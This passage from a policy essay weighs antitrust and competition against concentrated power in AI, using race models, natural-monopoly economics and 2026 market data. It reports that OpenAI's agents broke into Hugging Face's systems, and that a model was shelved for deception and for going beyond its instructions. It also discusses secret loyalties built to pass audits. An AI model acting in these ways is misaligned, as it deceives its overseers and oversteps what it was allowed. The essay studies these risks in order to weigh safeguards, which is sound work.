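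Training does shape behaviour, however. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvement carried over to a fresh test and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Regulators could reasonably demand good results on tests like these. But somebody has to describe a failure before anyone can test for it, and anyone who trained a secret loyalty into a model would design it to pass the tests.

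Crane's proposal would then become a system of tests and monitoring, which he also allows for. Someone would still have to decide what the AI systems should pursue and how to divide the gains, and whoever did would direct much of the economy. Crane hopes for "democratically accountable oversight" of these decisions but leaves open whether the firms should be state-owned or private.

### Power without a market

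An antitrust case usually begins with a firm's share of a market. A model that a company keeps for its own use has no customers, price or market share, yet it may be the company's most powerful model.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described a real example in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat, but both now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

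For a time, people at two companies knew about flaws in systems that many others relied on. They gained that knowledge without selling anything or shutting out a rival. If either company had tried to exploit the flaws, it might have broken anti-hacking laws, but an antitrust agency would have had no reason to investigate.

The companies behaved responsibly, and the separate discoveries suggest that neither had this ability to itself. Still, they had a good deal of choice about what to disclose. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two new attacks, neither of which affected a system in use, but in December the companies would not name the algorithms. Companies also hold back some capabilities of the models they sell. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release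 its Astra model broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

Supporters of structural rules can partly answer this objection, because an unreleased model still needs computers, and public-utility rules for cloud computing could require providers to report who is training what. Like structural separation, though, those rules might miss a developer with its own data centres. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that existing work against concentrated power is helpful, but that antitrust law will not produce the restrictions on AI systems themselves that she thinks necessary. She wants audits for secret loyalties, better security against tampering inside companies, and government AI trained to follow the law. These measures could apply even to a model that is never sold.

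### Where the power could go

The argument about redirection depends on the measures working. Hadshar's warning about government oversight also applies to technical safeguards. Audits for secret loyalties might stop a company from staging a coup, but they might also stop a well-meaning company from secretly adding a way to switch off its systems if a government abused them.

Power taken from an AI company could go to surviving firms, the state, foreign developers, or layers of the supply chain that the law does not cover. A gain by one of them would not be enough to confirm the argument, because every effective measure benefits somebody. Control would also have to stay about as concentrated as before, which is not the case in the four-way split of Meridian.

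**Surviving firms** gain when a breakup or ban weakens one company and its largest rivals take over its customers, engineers and computing contracts. The argument would be confirmed if, a few years later, the two or three leading firms held as large a share of frontier computing power as before, or if the same investors controlled all the pieces of a divided company. New independent developers at the frontier would count against it. But Hadshar agrees that executives of several evenly matched companies could together hold an intolerable amount of power, so it also matters whether they act independently.

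**The state** gains power when officials acquire control over what AI systems do. A licence that a minister can withdraw at will gives them much more of this control than a rule about published prices. It would be evidence of such control if officials could change a model's instructions, allocate computing power or demand special access without the consent of a court or legislature. Competition between companies may not prevent this. Hadshar points out that a head of state who wanted personally loyal military AI could buy it from several rival suppliers. If one company refused, another could take the contract.

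**Foreign developers** would gain if American measures slowed only American companies. Those companies have an interest in making this argument, and it is hard to test because foreign developers may be catching up anyway. A convincing case would show that foreign developers won users or closed the gap in capability faster than before the measure, and that no other change explained it. Even then, a foreign company that only drew level would disperse power, and Hadshar counts other countries as a possible check on an American AI project. Power would be redirected if a foreign developer or its government took over the dominant position.

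**Layers of the supply chain that a law leaves out** could gain power from it. If Congress separated models from cloud computing but did nothing about chips, developers might no longer depend on Microsoft and Amazon, but Nvidia might then decide who could compete. Signs of this would include chip costs taking a growing share of developers' income, suppliers demanding exclusive contracts, and developers losing their supply after a dispute. The 1956 AT&T settlement left a similar gap. Narechania and Sitaraman's duty of equal treatment would help if it covered chip suppliers.

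### When a transfer would still help

Someone who accepts that power would move to the state might still favour the move, even if power stayed just as concentrated. Courts can order a government to obey the law, and voters can dismiss it, which they cannot do to a company's executives. Hadshar finds that people disagree about whether they would rather have the US government or Google as dictator of the world. She thinks those who choose the government do so because they see it as representing people and facing stronger checks.

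This reply does little to address a transfer of power to a rival company, a chip supplier or a foreign developer. Courts may restrain a company in their jurisdiction, but voters cannot remove its managers, and a foreign developer may be beyond the control of both. The reply is stronger for a transfer to the state, because voters and courts can both check officials, but only as long as the new power does not help them escape those checks.

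Officials could quickly escape public control if AI systems loyal to a president replaced the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an illegal order. If a court then ruled against the president, there might be nobody to enforce the ruling. Secrecy would also weaken public control. Officials had good reasons to help keep the details of the encryption flaws quiet, but voters know too little about the flaws to judge how well officials handled them.

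Money could have the same effect more slowly. Hadshar compares a government that depends on AI revenue with one that depends on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained democratic, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because its government still needs other taxpayers. Hadshar expects all revenue will ultimately come from AI in one way or another. If Norway has remained democratic only because its government still needs other taxpayers, strong institutions might not protect a country that gets all its revenue from AI.

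Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that people who had fought for the vote would never let anyone take it away. Hadshar does not expect anyone to try in a country like the United States. She imagines elections in which candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Biased AI systems help choose the candidates, and most voters accept this because they are getting richer. A government could therefore be accountable when it took over an AI company and stop being accountable years later, without cancelling an election. Citizens would find it much easier to insist on conditions before such a takeover, while the government still needs their work and taxes, than to add them once they live on its payments.

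## The case that more competition makes advanced AI more dangerous

Splitting Meridian into four companies would also give each one a reason to outpace the others, and careful testing takes time. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore distrust breakups, the anti-monopoly movement's favorite remedy. They expect rivals to cut corners on safety to stay ahead, so they think dispersing AI development would raise the risk of a disastrous accident even as it lowered the risk of a dictatorship.

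### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this worry. They imagine n teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be so powerful that later ones won't matter.

Each team has a *capability*, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a *safety level*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The *probability of disaster* is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

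A team gains more by cutting corners when µ is small, because the teams are then close in capability and a reckless one can easily overtake a more capable one. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway.

*Enmity*, e, is how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. It therefore does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

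Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

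s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 1/5 and the probability rises to 80 per cent.

Careful teams end up at a low safety level because each can gain by cutting its own. If two teams start at 0.9, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 45 per cent chance of success, meaning that it builds an AI that works safely. If one team cuts its level to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its chance of success to 47.6 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, and each can improve its own chance of success by cutting further until both reach 0.5. Each then has only a 25 per cent chance of success, so both would have done better to stay at 0.9. Five teams would cut further still, because each is less likely to win and its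 own recklessness can cause a disaster only if it wins.

### When extra teams do not add risk

The answer changes with µ, e and what the teams know. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ | e | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
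| Everybody's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Only their own capability | 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 1% |

In the third row, knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous. A leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its safety until the rival has no reason to chase it, while a leader far ahead can be careful. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, and the lead is usually smaller when there are more competitors.

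In the last row, extra teams reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones take full precautions. If capability matters a lot, the strongest team wins, and the strongest of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Extra teams also add no risk as long as µ is at least en, because no team cuts corners. In the second row, that condition holds for two teams, which makes them perfectly safe, but not for five.

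The bleak results depend on several strong assumptions. One is that coming second is worth no more than coming last, although real companies can sell a slightly worse product and try again. Another is that precautions only ever slow a team down, although customers may pay more for a system that does as they ask. The results also assume that there is no regulator and that the teams make no agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a remedy.

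The race model also leaves out the danger of concentrated power, which matters for anti-monopoly politics. It counts only what the teams want, so a success scores 1 even if the winner uses its AI to rule everybody else. In the model, a single team with no rivals would take full precautions, and the risk of disaster would be zero.

Even so, the model suggests which anti-monopoly measures might be risky. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, but merger control is meant to prevent such mergers. A duty to sell computing power to everyone on equal terms would probably bring in more teams and narrow the gaps between them, raising n and lowering µ. Other measures might reduce the risk. Making Google choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models might leave one fewer developer. Limiting what the leading developer could charge would make coming second less bad, which is similar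 to lowering e.

Extra developers could also add danger even if they are not racing each other. Suppose one badly built system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of building one. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10 per cent with two developers and about 23 per cent with five.

### What concentration might prevent

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar takes seriously the argument that concentrating power could reduce some risks. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to rush. If one country held all the power, there would be no wars between great powers. And if only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, it would be much harder for anyone else to use AI to make a biological weapon.

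Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment research could reduce the same risks without putting anyone in charge of the world. The process of concentrating power could also be more dangerous than the resulting concentration. As one developer approaches permanent dominance, the others have more to lose and may take bigger gambles. The race model would represent this as a rise in enmity. Some safeguards help with both dangers. For example, an audit for tampering with a model's aims might catch a disloyal executive or a disloyal AI system. She finds it unclear whether concentration would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall.

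In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, she is more critical of the claim that only concentrated power can stop an AI takeover. She calls it "galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to trust, but she says the same of some arguments on the other side.

Campaigns against concentration could do harm. Hadshar warns that publicising how a small group might seize power could give such a group ideas. People who expect others to grab power might try to grab it first, and those who stand to gain from concentration would organise against the campaigns. She recommends less adversarial language, and measures that a would-be dictator would struggle to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits. The AI Now Institute, which wants a public fight over power, has chosen nearly the opposite strategy. Its supporters could reasonably reply that legislators are unlikely to pass transparency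 rules that powerful companies oppose unless voters are angry enough to demand them.

### One project or several

The case for several developers depends on how rivals affect each other's honesty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a plan to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

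Its researchers agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but they think the difference could be modest. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Rivalry can also improve safety, since it gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

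The effect on China is even less certain. Pooling all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to hold the American one back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A large official project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if the government had justified it as a way to beat China, a president might find it politically harder to pause.

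Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has the expertise to notice a competitor's wrongdoing and an interest in exposing it. With one project, few outsiders would have that expertise, so insiders could more easily build a secret loyalty into the AI undetected. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, while a sole project could keep its own, leaving nobody else with comparable AI to use against a coup. It would also work closely with the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

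A government could design a single project with safeguards, such as limiting it to basic training and safety testing and having it license its models to many companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought objects that such limits would be matters of policy, which the project might ignore once it was powerful enough; rivals are harder to eliminate by changing a policy.

A single merged project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and probably more government help, but it would be a more tempting target. A successful theft would also bring back some of the competition that the merger had removed.

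Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Its case for having several developers is strongest when they are independent of one another. Rivals that share investors, or that all depend on military contracts, would have less reason to expose one another.

### Whether competition has changed safety practice

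In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a policy with logic similar to the race model's. It wrote in its updated safety framework that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. The policy is evidence that the company expected pressure from rivals, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards.

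The clearest changes in 2026 were towards caution. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, and a rival that skipped this precaution could use that computing power for something else.

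OpenAI still moved quickly. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company required stronger safeguards and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

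OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model was reportedly expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a valuable product in the middle of a fast run of releases, although it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

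Other delays followed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was delaying the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer.

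Two leading developers slowed down while competing hard with each other, which counts against the crudest version of the race argument. But they were also under pressure to slow down. Agents had just broken into another company's systems, and, as TechSpot noted, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned companies little more than a week before OpenAI's August announcement that the Senate might act if they did not slow down. Fear of rivals may have kept the pauses short, or the companies may have needed no longer to fix the problems. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have paused without competitors. Its remark about the competitive disadvantage of pausing is weak evidence of how large that disadvantage was, because the remark also supports its request for rules that would bind its competitors.

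### What the trade-off turns on

Anyone choosing between one developer and several has to compare how much the choice changes each risk. Suppose that merging five developers into one would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 12 to 8 per cent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 to 10 per cent. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally terrible should oppose the merger. If the merger would instead cut the chance of disaster from 40 to 20 per cent, the same person should support it. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and accept that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. Such estimates are judgements untested by experiment, which is one reason informed people disagree so sharply.

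Enforceable safety rules that bind every developer could let a legislature encourage more developers, and so disperse power, without making the race more dangerous. In the first race example, with µ = 1 and e = 1, if a regulator enforces a minimum safety level of 0.9, no team gains by going higher. Every team therefore settles at 0.9, and the probability of disaster is 10 per cent whether there are two teams or five. The teams also gain from the rule. When there are two, each one's chance of success rises from 25 to 45 per cent.

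Some rules already apply to more than one developer. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and says they should "reduce, not increase, the concentration of power". In November, OpenAI praised competition in *People must remain in control of the future* for helping to prevent such concentration, but also asked frontier developers to accept shared limits. Such voluntary limits could conflict with antitrust law, whereas a statute would not depend on rivals agreeing.

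A real regulator would also find safety much harder to measure than a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI proposes to track progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but this measures ability rather than safety. Faisal reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the score is hard to compare between developers. OpenAI has not said who would check compliance. A national rule would also leave foreign developers free to race unless other countries adopted similar rules.

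The strictest rule would forbid superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until somebody knows how to make it safe. A reader of *New 80k problem profile* proposed this as the best answer to concentrated power. Hadshar replied that less capable AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to come much earlier.

Any rule needs someone to enforce it. Forethought suggests that developers might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. A body that could only refuse approval would be a check on every developer, but one that could also direct the training or use the resulting models would start to resemble the single project that Forethought advises against.

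## Does the AI industry tend towards monopoly?

Forethought advises against a single Western AI project, which a government would have to arrange. A single developer could also emerge without government action if AI is a natural monopoly. Breaking up that developer would raise costs, and all but one of the resulting companies might later fail. If AI is not a natural monopoly, there may be no monopoly for the anti-monopoly movement to break up.

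### When one firm is cheaper than two

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide the output between them,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Industries that tend towards monopoly usually do so because they have a large fixed cost and a small cost for each extra unit. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 1 cent to answer each query, and people will ask 100 billion queries before it goes out of date. A single firm spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or 2 cents a query. If two firms each train an equally good model and take half the queries, each spends $1.5 billion. Together they spend $3 billion, or 3 cents a query, and the public gains only a choice of supplier.

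The two firms would also struggle to coexist. Each could win customers by undercutting the other until the price reached 1 cent, and at that price neither would recover its $1 billion. One would probably give up, and the survivor could then raise its price.

The size of the market matters as much as the cost of training. With 10 trillion queries, one firm would spend $101 billion and two would spend $102 billion between them. One firm is still cheaper, but competition adds only about 1 per cent to the total, which most people would gladly pay.

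### Why AI might concentrate

Narechania made the natural monopoly argument about machine learning in 2022. Training a model is expensive but answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as more people use the model. He also argued, as Crane did later, that the first successful application could gain a lasting lead because its users supply data that improves it. Narechania and Sitaraman expect that in many fields only one or a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt) will survive for each type of application.

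Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, put more weight on how fast the fixed cost is growing. They cite estimates that spending on computing power for the leading AI systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As the cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Suppose developers together expect $60 billion of profit before training costs, and each must spend $10 billion on training. The market then has room for six developers. If the training cost triples while the expected profit only doubles, it has room for four. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster, so they identify a pressure towards monopoly but do not predict that a monopoly will form.

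They also think the AI industry resembles the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. User inertia helped the survivors then and could do so again. Engineers also prefer to work where they have the most computing power, which makes it harder for newcomers to hire them.

Companies that operate in several layers of the supply chain have further advantages. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells applications. Microsoft was once the only cloud provider OpenAI could use, and Korinek and Vipra point out that it could have used that position to stifle OpenAI when Microsoft began developing its own models. In October 2024, OpenAI required investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, to agree not to invest in its rivals.

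Customers find it hard to switch suppliers in the lower layers. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, some businesses said that even a 20 per cent discount would not persuade them to change cloud provider, and some providers charge customers for taking their data out. During a chip shortage, TSMC served Apple ahead of makers of other kinds of chips, and Apple reportedly reserved all of TSMC's capacity for the most advanced chips of the time. A large buyer can therefore keep rivals short of supplies without owning the supplier.

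Forecasts about the models themselves have held up less well. In the first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market for the most advanced models would probably be highly concentrated. GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. This doesn't refute a forecast about the long run, but it shows that a large lead can disappear quickly.

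### Goldstein and Salib's reply

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by a philosopher and a law professor, argues that the forecasters missed several things about how AI develops. The first is that the market is large relative to the cost of training a model. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, but OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and was probably spending around $5 billion on answering queries. Training costs of that size would not keep out a well-funded rival.

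They add that airlines and power stations also looked like natural monopolies and turned out not to be. Once a factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. AI developers are also short of capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. But this shortage helps a newcomer much less than a rival's full factory would, because the newcomer has to buy the same scarce chips.

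Strictly, Goldstein and Salib's figures support a milder claim than the title of their essay. If each extra query costs the same, any fixed cost satisfies the inequality. But they do show that the waste from having several developers is small compared with the market, which matters more for policy.

#### Fast following

Their central argument is that a company can wait some months after the best model appears and then match it for much less money. They call this fast following, and they give two reasons why it should continue.

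A model's capability rises with training compute according to a power law, so each further improvement needs a much larger increase in computing power. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.1. A follower that used a tenth of the leader's computing power, at a tenth of the cost, would make only about 26 per cent more errors, so the leader's advantage would be fairly modest.

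The second is that better training methods make any given level of capability cheaper to reach. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost halves every eight months. In their analogy, a nineteenth-century railway could not have charged monopoly prices for long if rivals could have laid the same track for half the price eight months later.

But with costs halving every eight months, matching a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million after six months and $125 million after two years. Costs fell much faster in Goldstein and Salib's best example. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. The halving rate alone would have reduced the cost of matching GPT-4 only to about $16 million by then. Critics replied that DeepSeek's figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein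 and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods for about the same $5 million.

Fast following is therefore real, but general progress in training methods does not fully explain it. Some followers also have unusually good engineers or learn from the leaders' models, and those advantages could disappear if the leaders became more secretive.

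#### Learning without users

Goldstein and Salib also reject the argument about user data. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends on engineers who can build good practice environments, and hardly at all on the number of customers. Too much training on customers' reactions can do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o began to flatter people excessively.

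Narechania and Sitaraman named reinforcement learning as one of the methods that would favour whichever company had the most users. Goldstein and Salib disagree with them about where the model's feedback comes from. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers, Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument. They accept that user data could matter again for work such as an electrician's, where a model might have to watch by video and direct a person's hands. Practice environments also cost money, and a newcomer that no longer needs millions of users may still need a great deal of computing power for all the model's attempts.

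#### Why some market power might help

Their last argument would apply even if AI were a natural monopoly. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new model. If rivals could copy it on the day of release, competition would drive the price down to the cost of running it, and the developer would not get its money back. If the developer stays ahead for six months and earns $200 million a month above its running costs, it recovers the $1 billion, makes another $200 million, and has a reason to develop the next model. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on this trade-off. Innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to push them, but not so much that they cannot profit from an advance.

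Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may be close to that point, with about four leading companies and many others close behind. If a natural monopoly in AI appeared, they would advise doing nothing for now. They most strongly criticize utility-style control of prices and quality, because a regulator would have to decide in advance which kinds of progress were worth paying for. They object less to measures that increase competition, though they doubt that a public developer would achieve much.

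The innovation argument is a good reason not to cap the price of a new model, but a weak reason not to separate cloud computing from models. It also rests on the assumption that faster progress is good. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to people who want AI to slow down for safety's sake, but they treat that as a separate question.

### Chips and cloud computing

The essay covers only general-purpose models, not chips or cloud computing, because those markets are older and others have studied them at length. Goldstein and Salib agree that both look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, but take no view on whether that will last. Nvidia's profit margins are still high, but AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take some of its business.

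Leaving out these layers makes their conclusion narrower than it first appears. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that if developers compete fiercely while one company supplies their chips, the supplier can raise its prices until it has taken most of the profit. Control over chips could also determine who gets to follow the leading developers. Fast following costs less than leading, but DeepSeek and the others still need many advanced chips, so a chip company or government could slow them down by withholding supplies, however clever their engineers were.

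Companies behind the leaders are already short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. It is impressive that such companies stay within months of the leaders, but it is not clear that they could do so with a hundredth of the leaders' spending.

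### The figures for 2026

Open-weight models provide the clearest test of fast following. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

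How far open-weight models lag behind the leaders varies with the task. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an overall lag of three months in October 2025, but about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a similar lag in hacking ability. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that no single figure shows which capabilities the followers have matched.

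It is also unclear whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI's overall figure for the lag rose from three months to four. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Mozilla strongly supports open software, but the two results may differ simply because they measure different things.

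Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American competition policy relies on foreign companies to hold down prices. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

Prices fit Goldstein and Salib's account fairly well. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released in August 2025. Models that trail the leaders also cost less. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. An open model two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost 30 per cent as much.

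That last comparison also shows the limits of fast following. Some customers pay more than three times as much for a model that scores two points higher. They may be reluctant to switch, or the two-point difference may reflect work that the cheaper model cannot do. Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, favours the second explanation. Open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, but by then closed models are doing more valuable tasks.

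No company has held on to a dominant share of the model market. It is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, and their ranking keeps changing. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Google's share was 7 per cent. By spring 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models that scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch AI's index. ChatGPT still had more than 900 million weekly users, but Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in revenue.

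The markets for AI chips and cloud computing look concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics chips in data centres. That figure exaggerates Nvidia's control over AI because it excludes the chips that Google designs for itself, but no other chip seller came close. Amazon had between 30 and 40 per cent of the cloud market around 2021, and Microsoft about 20 per cent, according to figures collected by Narechania and Sitaraman. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, so a newcomer would now have to spend much more to match them.

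The best evidence that the AI industry tends towards monopoly may be Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing. According to Fortune, it disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. In 2022 Narechania accepted that natural monopoly wastes less in software than in electricity, because writing a program costs little compared with building power plants and a grid, but leading AI developers now commit money on the scale of a national grid.

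A new competitor could spend less than the $895 billion, because much of that computing power will presumably answer customers' queries, and a smaller company would need less of it. The market is also growing quickly, with Anthropic's revenue up twelvefold in a year. But long contracts take scarce capacity off the market, as Apple's did at TSMC, and few other companies could persuade suppliers to sign contracts of that size. The number of companies at the very front could shrink even while the number close behind them grows.

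### Low prices and dispersed power

Goldstein and Salib sketch a scenario that shows why prices are a poor guide to power. In it, the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition is so fierce that only 1 per cent of this revenue is profit. Each company therefore makes $100 billion a year, no more than the most successful technology companies make today, and most of the gains go to everybody else.

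An antitrust agency would have no objection to this world. But each company's models would do about 1.5 per cent of the world's paid work, and Goldstein and Salib themselves describe the companies as "immensely powerful". Customers could leave a company that overcharged them, but they could not easily tell if its models had a secret loyalty, and they would have no reason to check while prices were low.

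Fast following disperses some kinds of power. A company that threatens to cut off a hospital or a government has less leverage if the customer can download a model that is only a few months behind. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A four-month lag is very reassuring for anyone worried about depending on a few suppliers.

It is less reassuring about what a leader could do during those four months. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could produce the runaway lead Hadshar fears. They expect the leader to keep pulling away only if further progress does not get harder too quickly.

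### How long a lead would matter

Mozilla's figures make it possible to work out roughly when a lag of a few months would become dangerous. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a company that is L months ahead can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its followers can. With D at 5.5 months and a lag of 4.4 months, the leader's advantage is 1.74 times. When the leader can manage a twelve-hour task, the follower can manage one of about seven hours. If progress speeds up, the same lag gives a much larger advantage:

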